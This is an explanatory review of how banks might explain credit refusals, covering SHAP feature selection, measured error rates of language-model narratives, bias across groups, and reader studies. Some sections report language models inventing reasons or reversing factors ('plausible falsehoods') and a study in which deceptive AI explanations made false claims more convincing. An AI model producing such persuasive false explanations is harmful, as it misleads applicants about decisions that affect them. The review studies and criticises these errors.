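Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, which resembles a test of sufficiency, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features and checked whether the model refused that person too. In the second, which resembles a test of comprehensiveness, they improved the named features and compared the drop in estimated risk with the drop from improving random features or features closely correlated with the named ones.

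A tool can easily pass the first test by naming a feature that the model ignores but that closely tracks one it uses, because people with similar values of the named feature will mostly be refused too. The second test catches most of these cases, because improving the ignored feature would not change the decision. The best tools passed both tests on simple and complex models.

All of these tools used SHAP and picked the features that contributed most towards refusal. Tools that ranked features by the size of their contribution, ignoring its direction, did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones, as did LIME. Part of the reason is that a tool that ignores direction can name a feature that helped the applicant. LIME's poor results on complex models fit an objection by Nair and colleagues, who argue that a linear model fitted around the applicant can't explain her distance from an approved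 person whose record is very different.

The tests also make the disagreement between methods less worrying. The successful tools often identified the same features, which had little in common with those identified by the unsuccessful tools. The successful tools' results still didn't match exactly, but FinRegLab describes some variation as normal even among the best tools, because the benchmark group, the data sample and other technical details all affect the result. Lenders initially tried explaining a complex model through a second, simpler one that imitates its results, but the framework advises against using this method for refusal notices at all.

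These results favour SHAP over its main competitors for selecting features, but they don't show that dividing joint effects equally is right, since none of the tools handled them differently. They also cover only the choice of features. The credit bureau had required the researchers to conceal some feature names, and the companies did not turn their selections into reasons for applicants to read.

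In a separate task, the companies looked for changes that could get each person approved within a year. On the complex models, changing a few features was often not enough, because each had so little weight. Blattner and colleagues found that changing broader groups of related features could offer a plausible route to approval. This also supports basing notices on factors instead of single features, provided each group is narrow enough for the applicant to recognise what it refers to.

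## Whether the wording keeps what the figures say

Once the bank has chosen the factors, it has to turn them into sentences. People who favour templates don't trust a language model to do this, while people who favour narratives think it can do it well enough. Researchers have measured how often language models make mistakes at this step, and the error rates depend heavily on the model and on what it has to write.

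### Value, sign and rank accuracy

Most of these studies measure three kinds of accuracy. Value accuracy is the share of stated feature values that match the person's record. Sign accuracy is the share of features that the text correctly describes as counting for or against the person. Rank accuracy is the share of features that the text places correctly in the order of importance.

Suppose a letter to the hypothetical applicant put her credit history first, her credit use second and her enquiries third, and gave her credit use as 78 percent instead of 88. Its sign accuracy would be 100 percent and its value accuracy 67 percent. Its rank accuracy would be 33 percent, because swapping two features puts both in the wrong place.

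Checking hundreds of narratives by hand is slow, so researchers use a second language model to extract the claims. They give it the narrative but not the attributions, and it records the value, direction and rank stated for each feature. A simple program then compares this record with the original figures. Language models tend to favour text from their own family, so Van den Bulck and colleagues chose an extractor from xAI, which had made none of the models that wrote the narratives. They checked 100 of the extractor's records by hand, and 94 were fully correct.

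Studies differ in how they score vague wording. If a letter gives one value correctly, another wrongly and a third only as "high", Van den Bulck and colleagues leave out the vague one and score the letter at 50 percent. He and Martens count it as correct, which gives 67 percent. Under their rule, a narrative can score well by avoiding numbers.

All three measures also leave out anything a text adds to the figures. The narrative that described the hypothetical applicant's budget as stretched would score 100 percent on each, although almost half of its words went beyond the data.

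### Copying a ranking and guessing one

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested whether language models can reproduce a ranking of features. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on LendingClub loans with 24 features, then ranked the features by importance for each of 500 loans. GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to return each ranking unchanged. The only mistake in 3,000 outputs was in a feature about missed payments, where Claude changed the period from the past two years to the past two months.

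This is weak evidence for narratives, because the models had to produce lists, not prose. The prompt instructed them to copy the order exactly and give no explanation, so they did not have to describe the direction of any effect or connect sentences. Geng and colleagues also point out that they never supplied a shuffled ranking alongside the borrower's data, which would have shown whether a model follows the ranking it receives or produces its own ranking of what matters in lending.

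In a second test, the language models received the borrower's data and the predicted risk, but no ranking of the features, and had to name the four most important ones. The table shows how many of the true top four they named, on average.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Boosted trees, no examples | Boosted trees, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
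| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would find 17 percent of the true ones on average. Three of the six averages without examples are below that. The language models probably chose features that usually matter in lending, while these credit models relied on others. In nearly 3,000 attempts without examples, no language model found all four.

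Some of the misses may be harmless. One ranking in the paper starts with the borrower's highest and lowest FICO scores. These carry almost the same information, so a sensible writer might mention only one. But even the best average is about two correct reasons out of four. That is far too few for a refusal letter, so a bank that uses a language model has to give it the ranking.

### Plausible falsehoods

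Van den Bulck and colleagues asked for prose, which is closer to a real letter. They trained a model on each of four datasets, covering German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and American law school applicants, to make a decision such as refusing a loan or a promotion. From each dataset they took 100 people who had received the unfavourable decision. Five language models then wrote a narrative of up to 250 words for each person, based on the three features with the largest attributions. The table gives the averages over all four datasets.

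| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five models copied numbers fairly well, but they differed widely in how accurately they stated the direction of each factor's effect. With three features per letter, a sign accuracy of 98.6 percent means that between 1.4 and 4.2 percent of letters contain a reversed reason, depending on how often errors fall in the same letter. A bank that sent 10,000 refusals would mislead 140 to 420 people about the direction of a factor. With GPT-4o mini, it would mislead at least 2,880. None of the five was among the strongest models available when the researchers ran the study in October 2026, so a bank could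 probably make fewer errors with a stronger one.

The researchers call the most common error a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions. Usually the text presents a fact that counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. This mistake is easy to make with the German data, where having no checking account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history each counted in applicants' favour, though they sound like problems. These three values caused 43 percent of the sign errors in that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did 80 to 94 percent of the time.

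The language models seem to fall back on what a feature's name suggests. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why self-explanations state wrong directions. Replacing names with placeholders, as Burton and colleagues did, would remove that cue.

A language model asked to justify a refusal can also invent a reason when the figures in its prompt don't contain one. Two of the models did this for the Portuguese students whose three listed features had all counted in their favour. The figures probably lacked a reason because the attributions measured each student's distance from an average prediction, while the decision depended on a fixed threshold of 10 percent. A student with a 12 percent chance of failing could be better than average on every important feature and still end up in remedial classes.

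The remedy is to give the writer only factors that counted against the person. If the bank compares the applicant with people who just passed, there will always be at least one such factor, because the attributions add up to her score minus theirs, which is negative. A comparison with all applicants doesn't guarantee this, because a strict bank may refuse someone with an above-average score.

The same remedy would prevent the error that accounts for most wrong directions, because the prompt would contain no favourable attribution to reverse. The letter would then leave out the applicant's strengths, but a US refusal notice doesn't have to mention them.

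### Unequal errors between groups

A language model that makes the same mistakes for everyone can still treat some groups worse than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for the causes by generating narratives from three kinds of prompt. The first disclosed personal attributes such as sex, race or age, the second withheld them, and the third swapped one attribute, such as female for male, and left the rest of the record unchanged. Any difference between groups that remains when the attributes are withheld must come from the rest of the record, while a change in the text after a swap is caused by the attribute itself.

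Work experience in the Saudi data shows how ordinary feature values can cause unequal errors. Having one to five years of experience helped employees in every case, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience shows commitment. Of the women in the sample, 53 percent had one to five years of experience, compared with 26 percent of the men. As a result, the model correctly described whether the most important feature counted for or against the employee for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. Younger employees had the same problem, and relabelling them as older barely changed the accuracy of their narratives, from 34 to 32 percent.

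Disclosing an attribute had a different effect, mainly on tone and on what the text covered. The researchers measured tone by counting positive and negative words:

$$\text{tone}=\frac{\text{positive words}-\text{negative words}}{\text{positive words}+\text{negative words}}$$

GPT-4.1's narratives for girls in the student data scored 0.44, and those for boys scored 0.37. When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys and changed nothing else in their records, their score fell to 0.36. This is a small effect, equivalent to about one positive word becoming negative in a letter with 20 positive or negative words. Race had a larger effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclaimers that race and gender had played no role. Relabelling non-white law school applicants as white reduced the share of narratives with a disclaimer from 38 to 10 percent.

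Withholding the attributes removes most of these changes in tone and content, but it can create new errors. GPT-4o mini wrote to some Saudi employees who had outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers". It misstated this value in 6 of 38 cases when it was given their personal attributes and in 20 of 38 when it wasn't. The researchers don't explain why.

Differences between groups were not significant only when one of the two most expensive models was used and the attributes were withheld. Even then, 100 people per dataset are too few to reveal small differences. The researchers worry that poorer institutions will send worse explanations. Price is a weak reason to choose a cheaper model, since 250 words from Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost roughly a quarter of a cent at the rates they list. Privacy is a better reason to use a small model, but applicants then get less accurate explanations.

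### Checking and rewriting

A system can also use the extracted claims to correct a narrative before anyone reads it. In the simplest version that He and Martens tested, a language model extracts the claims from a draft and a program compares them with the attributions. The writer then receives the names of the features that the draft gives an incorrect value, sign or rank, but not the correct figures, and tries again. Other versions add a critic that tells the writer what to change. Some also include an editor that suggests ways to improve the flow.

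Every version started from the same 100 drafts about credit, students, football matches, diabetes and strokes. The table shows how many narratives still contained a detected error when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the roles.

| System | First draft | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error reports only | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Critic, summarised by a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 |
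| Critic, written by rules | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Summarised critic and editor | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Rule-based critic and editor | 30 | 22 | 25 |

Claude could look up the correct figure in its original prompt once it had the error's location. DeepSeek-V3.2 needed more guidance. It left 14 faulty narratives when it received only error reports and 5 when it also received the critic's instructions on what to change.

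The editor undid most of the gains. For example, it asked the writer to group favourable factors together, so their order no longer matched their importance. It also sometimes suggested reversing a factor's influence to fit common sense. A bank could easily repeat this mistake by correcting a letter and then asking for smoother prose. The comparison with the figures should come after any change of style.

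The extractor introduced some of the remaining errors by misreading the narratives. In a narrative about a football match, the factors appeared in the right order, but words such as "slightly" and "minor" made their relative importance unclear. Another version, which called one factor the "second most impactful", passed the check. Letters that state the order explicitly are easier for software to check, and probably easier for people to understand.

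The critic's instructions could also be useless. One narrative mentioned its four factors in the correct order but introduced the least important with "most critically". The extractor detected the ranking error, but the critic's instructions were to move sentences that were already in the right place and change nothing else, so the error remained.

When He and Martens allowed up to nine rewrites, most models made nearly all their progress in the first two. Having five language models vote on what each text claimed reduced Claude's remaining failures from three to one. But DeepSeek was the best of the five at identifying those claims, and voting made some of its results worse because weaker models outvoted it. Longer explanations were harder to correct. GPT-5's final accuracy fell from 98.9 percent with four factors to 94.0 percent with eight.

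A bank should expect smaller gains than the table shows. He and Martens generated four sets of first drafts and deliberately used the worst, to leave room for improvement. They also counted errors with the same kind of check that the system was meant to pass, and they reviewed by hand only the narratives that failed it. In an earlier study, an extractor based on GPT-4o let no errors through, but a bank should still have a person read a sample of the letters that pass.

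### "Because", "led to" and unsupported advice

A letter can pass all these checks and still mislead the applicant by using causal language. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) discusses an algorithm that estimates people's risk of long-term unemployment. Being 56 or older raises the estimate. An adviser who reads that a person's risk is high because of their age is likely to conclude that age itself makes long-term unemployment more likely, which the attribution doesn't establish.

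*XAI Handbook* (2021) rejects causal interpretations of SHAP and LIME altogether, partly because these methods feed the model unrealistic combinations of features. That is too strict for a scorecard, where low points for credit use lower the total. "Because" is accurate in a refusal letter if it clearly refers to the score, but it can also be used to make much larger claims, as these invented sentences show.

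| Sentence | What the bank would need to support it |
|---|---|
| We refused your application mainly because of your credit use. | An attribution and a stated comparison group |
| Because your history is short, your credit use counted for more. | A test showing that the model treats the two factors together |
| High credit use leads people to miss payments. | Research that separates cause from correlation |
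| Rising living costs led you to use more credit. | Information about her life that the scorecard doesn't contain |

The bank can support only the first sentence. Its scorecard adds points, so the second is false, and the bank has no evidence for the other two. Sign accuracy would not distinguish between the four sentences, since they all describe credit use as a disadvantage.

The narrative from Van den Bulck and colleagues that suggested a smaller loan gets every figure right but contains other unsupported statements. One is that the German borrower's low checking account balance "signals limited financial cushion", although the attribution shows only that the balance counted against the application, not why. The narrative also includes advice to ask for a loan of about 18 months instead of 48. Repaying the 5,096 Deutschmarks in 18 months would raise the monthly payment from about 106 to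 283 marks before interest, which the borrower might not be able to afford. The bank could run the credit model to see whether the shorter loan would be approved, but it would have to ask the borrower whether the payments were affordable.

Strict instructions don't reliably prevent such additions. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that explains predictions of which heart failure patients will die in hospital. Ordinary code wrote the passages about the most important factors and the patient's measurements. A language model then combined these with medical knowledge and the patient's notes. Despite detailed rules, it added information that none of its sources contained. In some runs, a small model wrote that patients were receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed they weren't.

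One of the system's sample explanations attributes a patient's low oxygen to a likely build-up of fluid in the lungs and recommends closer monitoring of the kidneys. A doctor may welcome such inferences and can judge them against the patient's condition. Someone refused a loan can't inspect the credit model, so they have no similar way to tell which parts of a letter are inferences.

Software could catch more of these additions than it does now. He and Martens's extractor already records any assumption in a text about why a feature mattered, but their program compares only values, signs and ranks. Earlier researchers tried to score assumptions by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. He and Martens repeated this in a pilot and got uninformative results. Even a reliable score would detect only implausible causes, but plausible ones are more likely to mislead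 an applicant.

For a refusal letter, the bank could use a stricter rule and reject any draft in which the extractor finds an assumed cause. It could also reject any advice that doesn't match a change it has tested on the credit model. This would block some harmless sentences, but the bank could send its ordinary template instead.

### Errors in templates

Templates can also contain unsupported causes or give the wrong direction for an influence. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022), which covers ways to turn word importance scores into sentences, includes the fixed phrase "The model predicted this label, because". The template that Cedro and Martens tested described an unfavourable loan amount as a positive influence. In both cases a person chose the wording, and the software repeated it whenever the template applied.

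A template is therefore not always more accurate than a good language model. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applicants and its software sends the phrase "too many cards" to 2,000 of them, including 200 who have no card. Those 200 false explanations fall within the range of 140 to 420 faulty letters calculated above for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

With the template, one change corrects the error for everyone, and the bank could find the problem before sending any letters. If each of the template's four factors had five ranges of points, an officer would need to check only 20 combinations of phrase and range. The language model's errors could appear in any letter, so the bank would have to check every one.

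## What readers do with a fluent explanation

Supporters of all five views assume that a stated reason helps someone. The studies behind that assumption measure several kinds of help, and an explanation that provides one kind may not provide another.

| Outcome | What would show it for the loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Liking the text | She rates the letter as clear and convincing. |
| Understanding the model | She can predict how the bank would score a slightly different application. |
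| Acting or contesting well | She corrects a wrong entry, or makes a change that gets her a loan. |
| Trusting only when trust is deserved | She accepts a correct refusal and disputes a mistaken one. |

Ratings of explanations are the easiest measure to collect, but they are a poor guide to other measures. In 2020 Gajos and Glassman reported two online experiments and one in-person study that tested ways of evaluating explanations. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made real decisions with an AI system's help, and neither did their success at guessing the system's answers.

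### Narratives compared with SHAP charts

Martens and colleagues first asked people whether they liked the narratives. Online workers without data science training found them convincing in 93 percent of cases, and data scientists in 78 percent. The online workers saw the narratives without the SHAP values, so they couldn't tell whether the two matched. One narrative printed in the paper describes a loan applicant as a homeowner, although the data show that he rents. The researchers still describe the text as natural and sufficiently detailed.

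The last survey tested understanding by having 68 people play a bank employee and answer four kinds of question, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart.

| Question | Correct with a narrative | Correct with a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reasons? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
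| Would you lend? (Same answer as the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The gap on the first question probably overstates the benefit, because GPT-4 was prompted to end each narrative with a summary. Narratives still did better by 16 points on the second question, which is a fairer test. The difference on the third could easily be due to chance. Each question also concerned a different applicant, and some applicants may have been easier to understand than others.

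The paper suggests that narratives ultimately support better decisions, but the tie on the last question is not evidence of this. Readers' agreement with the model would be weak evidence of better decisions anyway, because the model can be wrong.

In a newer experiment, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 paid online volunteers seven charts, including one about credit risk, with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants rated their own understanding of the model and their trust in its predictions on a five-point scale. The text raised the ratings for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and those for trust from 3.76 to 4.01. People who felt they understood more also trusted more, and this accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust. The experiment did not test whether anyone's understanding was correct.

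The text also gave information that was not in the charts, because the prompt asked for any known improvements in accuracy. The text about a circuit board, for example, said that such charts had helped inspectors find 93 percent of defects instead of 82. Of the seven texts, this one raised participants' feeling of understanding the most. Its accuracy figures could lead a reader to trust the system more without helping them understand the chart. Participants spent only about 5 percent longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance, so many of them may have skimmed it.

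Other comparisons also rely on ratings. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports that laypeople found SHAP charts easier to understand with explanatory text, while experts gained little. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mention a pilot study in which participants preferred narratives to SHAP charts.

More trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested how well people understood six kinds of explanation for biased models. The kinds they understood better generally produced less trust, largely because readers noticed the bias. A bank that chose its letters by how much trust they produced might reject the ones that best revealed a fault in its model.

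### Empty reasons

People may also respond to the form of a reason more than to its content. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the classic experiment. An experimenter asked 120 people at a university copying machine for permission to go first. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

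| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Asking to use a copier "because I have to make copies" gives an empty reason, since everyone at the machine has to make copies. This reason worked as well as a real one for small favours but had no effect for big ones. If the result carries over to lending, it is mildly reassuring, because a refused loan matters more to most people than a short wait.

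The researchers also posted a pointless questionnaire with various covering letters. Among doctors, 55 percent returned it when the letter followed a form that the researchers considered usual, and 32 percent when it did not. Among people picked from the telephone directory, the figures were 20 and 37 percent. These opposite results are a poor basis for predicting how people respond to official letters.

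Even the copying-machine result is uncertain. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, calculates that the 33-point gain from the empty reason for small favours has a standard error of 14 points. When small and large favours are combined, the gain is 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11.

Valerie Folkes ran a partial replication in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). People agreed less often when the experimenter's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling really sick, so the content of the reason mattered. Two further studies in the paper also failed to reproduce the original result. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular one that people will agree to a request if any reason follows "because".

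Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people with a background in IT used an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten got more detailed ones about calories and nutrition. Two of the people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those with empty explanations and all ten with detailed ones. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

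With ten people in each group, the difference in meal choices could be due to chance. The supposedly empty text also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people who chose the salad after reading it gave that result as their motive. They may have believed this unsupported promise rather than responded to the word "because".

Preference studies have a similar problem. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked participants which of two explanations would be more useful to a bank customer. One was that the bank would have refused an invented applicant even if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318. The other added "because your Age is 57". Participants preferred feedback with an added reason, but the researchers would have needed to test an empty reason as well to tell whether the content made the difference.

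Readers can also make the opposite mistake and disbelieve a true reason because it looks odd. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A bank with an odd but accurate model therefore has a motive to give familiar reasons instead of the real ones.

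### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Language models can make the problem worse by writing a specific argument for a false conclusion. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, often wrongly, and people could change their ratings. About half the participants also saw explanations written by GPT-3.

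A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The label had the larger effect, but the explanation added more than 40% to it in both cases. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not clearly protect people.

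The paper also reports that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. That comparison is less convincing, because an honest explanation can't do much to strengthen belief in a true headline that someone already believes. Readers showed some resistance to bad logic, believing false headlines less when the conclusion didn't follow from the explanation, but bad logic made no clear difference for true headlines.

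Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested more directly whether people trust the right answers. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong. The published accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates.

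| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |

An argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Adding arguments against it seemed to help them reject wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their own results, people shown the written reasoning had the same overall accuracy, 60.4 percent.

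### Whether readers notice an unfaithful reason

People notice invented details more easily than missing steps. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one scene each, with a picture, a model's moral judgement and the model's explanation. The researchers had planted an error in most of the explanations, and they asked each person whether the explanation contained one. About 69 percent reported an error when the explanation contradicted itself and 66 percent when it contained invented details, but only 39 percent did when it left out an important step. When there was no planted error, 16 percent still reported one.

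These readers could compare the text with the picture, and the question prompted them to look for errors. A refused applicant can compare her letter with her own records but not with the model.

| Error in the letter | What the applicant could find out |
|---|---|
| It gives her credit use as 78 percent instead of 88. | Her card statements show the right figure. |
| It describes her budget as stretched. | She may know that it isn't, but not whether the bank considered it. |
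| It gives late payments as the main reason. | Her record can't show how much they counted. |
| It leaves out her credit use. | Her record can't show that it counted. |

She is therefore least able to detect the errors that matter most for faithfulness. Reading carefully may not help. An applicant sees only one letter, and Palod and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

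Readers can misunderstand even long accounts of a model's reasoning. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people to identify which steps in a model's written reasoning influenced other steps. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Even when a large majority agreed on an answer, it was correct only 40 percent of the time.

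There is some evidence that explanations can make readers more critical. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), a language model generated possible patterns behind the words that a fake-review detector relied on. Participants compared these patterns with their own reasoning and became more selective about when to rely on the detector. But they tended to accept explanations that matched their existing rules of thumb. That habit would not protect an applicant from a false claim about late payments, because most people already expect lenders to hold late payments against them.

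### Confidence, sources and tone

A stated confidence level may change how much people trust a system without improving their decisions. According to Palod and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores brought trust closer to a system's accuracy but didn't make people's decisions more accurate. Among answers with similar scores, people still couldn't tell which were wrong. In the meal-planning experiment, four people chose the salad because the app reported high certainty. But Eiband and colleagues had simulated the recommendations, so no working system had calculated that certainty.

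A percentage could also confuse a loan applicant, because the bank might be confident that she would default but unsure which factor mattered most. Her score and the pass mark would be more useful, since they show how far she was from approval.

Giving readers the underlying evidence looks more promising. Palod and colleagues also describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people relied mainly on the evidence and used explanations as a supplement. A refusal letter could link each figure to the credit report it came from and give the date, though the link couldn't show which factor was the bank's main reason.

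Tone can affect how closely people check a text. Park and colleagues found that phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral wording. If half of readers would report an error in neutral text, about 38 percent would do so in confident text. The confident wording barely changed people's agreement or stated trust, so a survey of attitudes would have missed the effect.

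That result concerns confidence, not warmth. A warm letter might make a refused applicant feel that arguing would be rude, or it might make her more willing to call the bank. The bank could find out by randomly assigning refused applicants to a plain or a warm letter with the same reasons and figures, then counting how many disputes each letter produced and how many were justified.

Adding warmth also makes an explanation longer. The 2025 review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations, repeated variables and more separate ideas slowed readers down and left them less satisfied. If the bank adds a sentence to be kind, one about how to dispute an error would probably help more than general reassurance.

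### Volunteers, applicants and loan officers

Most of this evidence comes from people who had no loan at stake. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) had laypeople judge explanations in written scenarios, such as one in which a bank refuses 67-year-old Jane a loan to renovate her home. None of the credit experiments described here followed people whom a lender had actually refused. People who imagine a refusal can report whether a letter seems fair, but they can't check it against their own bank statements.

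Loan officers need different evidence because they can still change the outcome. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants decided on loan applications with AI assistance. Twelve found rule-based explanations useful, while twelve complained that the rules lacked reasoning. Counterfactual explanations generally lowered participants' understanding of the information on screen, which counts against the view that they are the easiest kind to follow. These findings are mainly reactions to an interface, so a study of working loan officers should measure whether explanations help them overrule the model when it is wrong.

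Specialist knowledge may not be enough to recognize a wrong prediction from its explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the GDPR and showed them two loan refusals, one based on a correct prediction of high risk and the other on a wrong one. Whether the prediction was correct had no particular effect on their answers. This is not so surprising, since an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong prediction.

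The two-sided format that Palod and colleagues tested seems worth trying with loan officers. A bank could show the score beside a list of the factors that helped the applicant and those that hurt. It should also show the officer information the model didn't use, such as a letter about a hospital stay, because a list of attributions can't include it.

### Finding mistakes in a record

The best argument for giving an applicant plain reasons is that they can help her find a mistake in the bank's information about her. She can do this without understanding the model, because she knows some of those facts better than the bank does.

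Suppose a credit bureau has left out the applicant's oldest account, so the bank scores her credit history as 3 years instead of 10. Ten years would have been enough for approval. If the letter lists the length of her credit history as a main reason and includes the 3-year figure, she can spot the mistake without knowing anything about Shapley values. If it lists only "length of credit history", she may assume that 10 years was too short. A letter that falsely gives her late payments as the reason would lead her to check the wrong part of her record.

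Faithful reasons can also discourage discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a lender free to give unfaithful reasons could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and cite an innocuous factor instead.

Participants in the experiments on persuasion mostly had to judge whether an AI system's answer was right. An applicant checking her own record has a much easier task, so the experiments don't undermine this argument. They do suggest that a letter should make its facts easy to find and not try to convince her that the refusal was correct.

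Researchers could test this without waiting for real refusals. They could give volunteers an invented financial history and a letter refusing them credit based on a record of that history with one mistake in it. One group's letter could use reason codes, another's a filled template and a third's a narrative, all naming the same factors. To measure whether the volunteers could contest the refusal, the researchers would count how many found the mistake and how many disputed correct entries, although the volunteers would still only be imagining the refusal.
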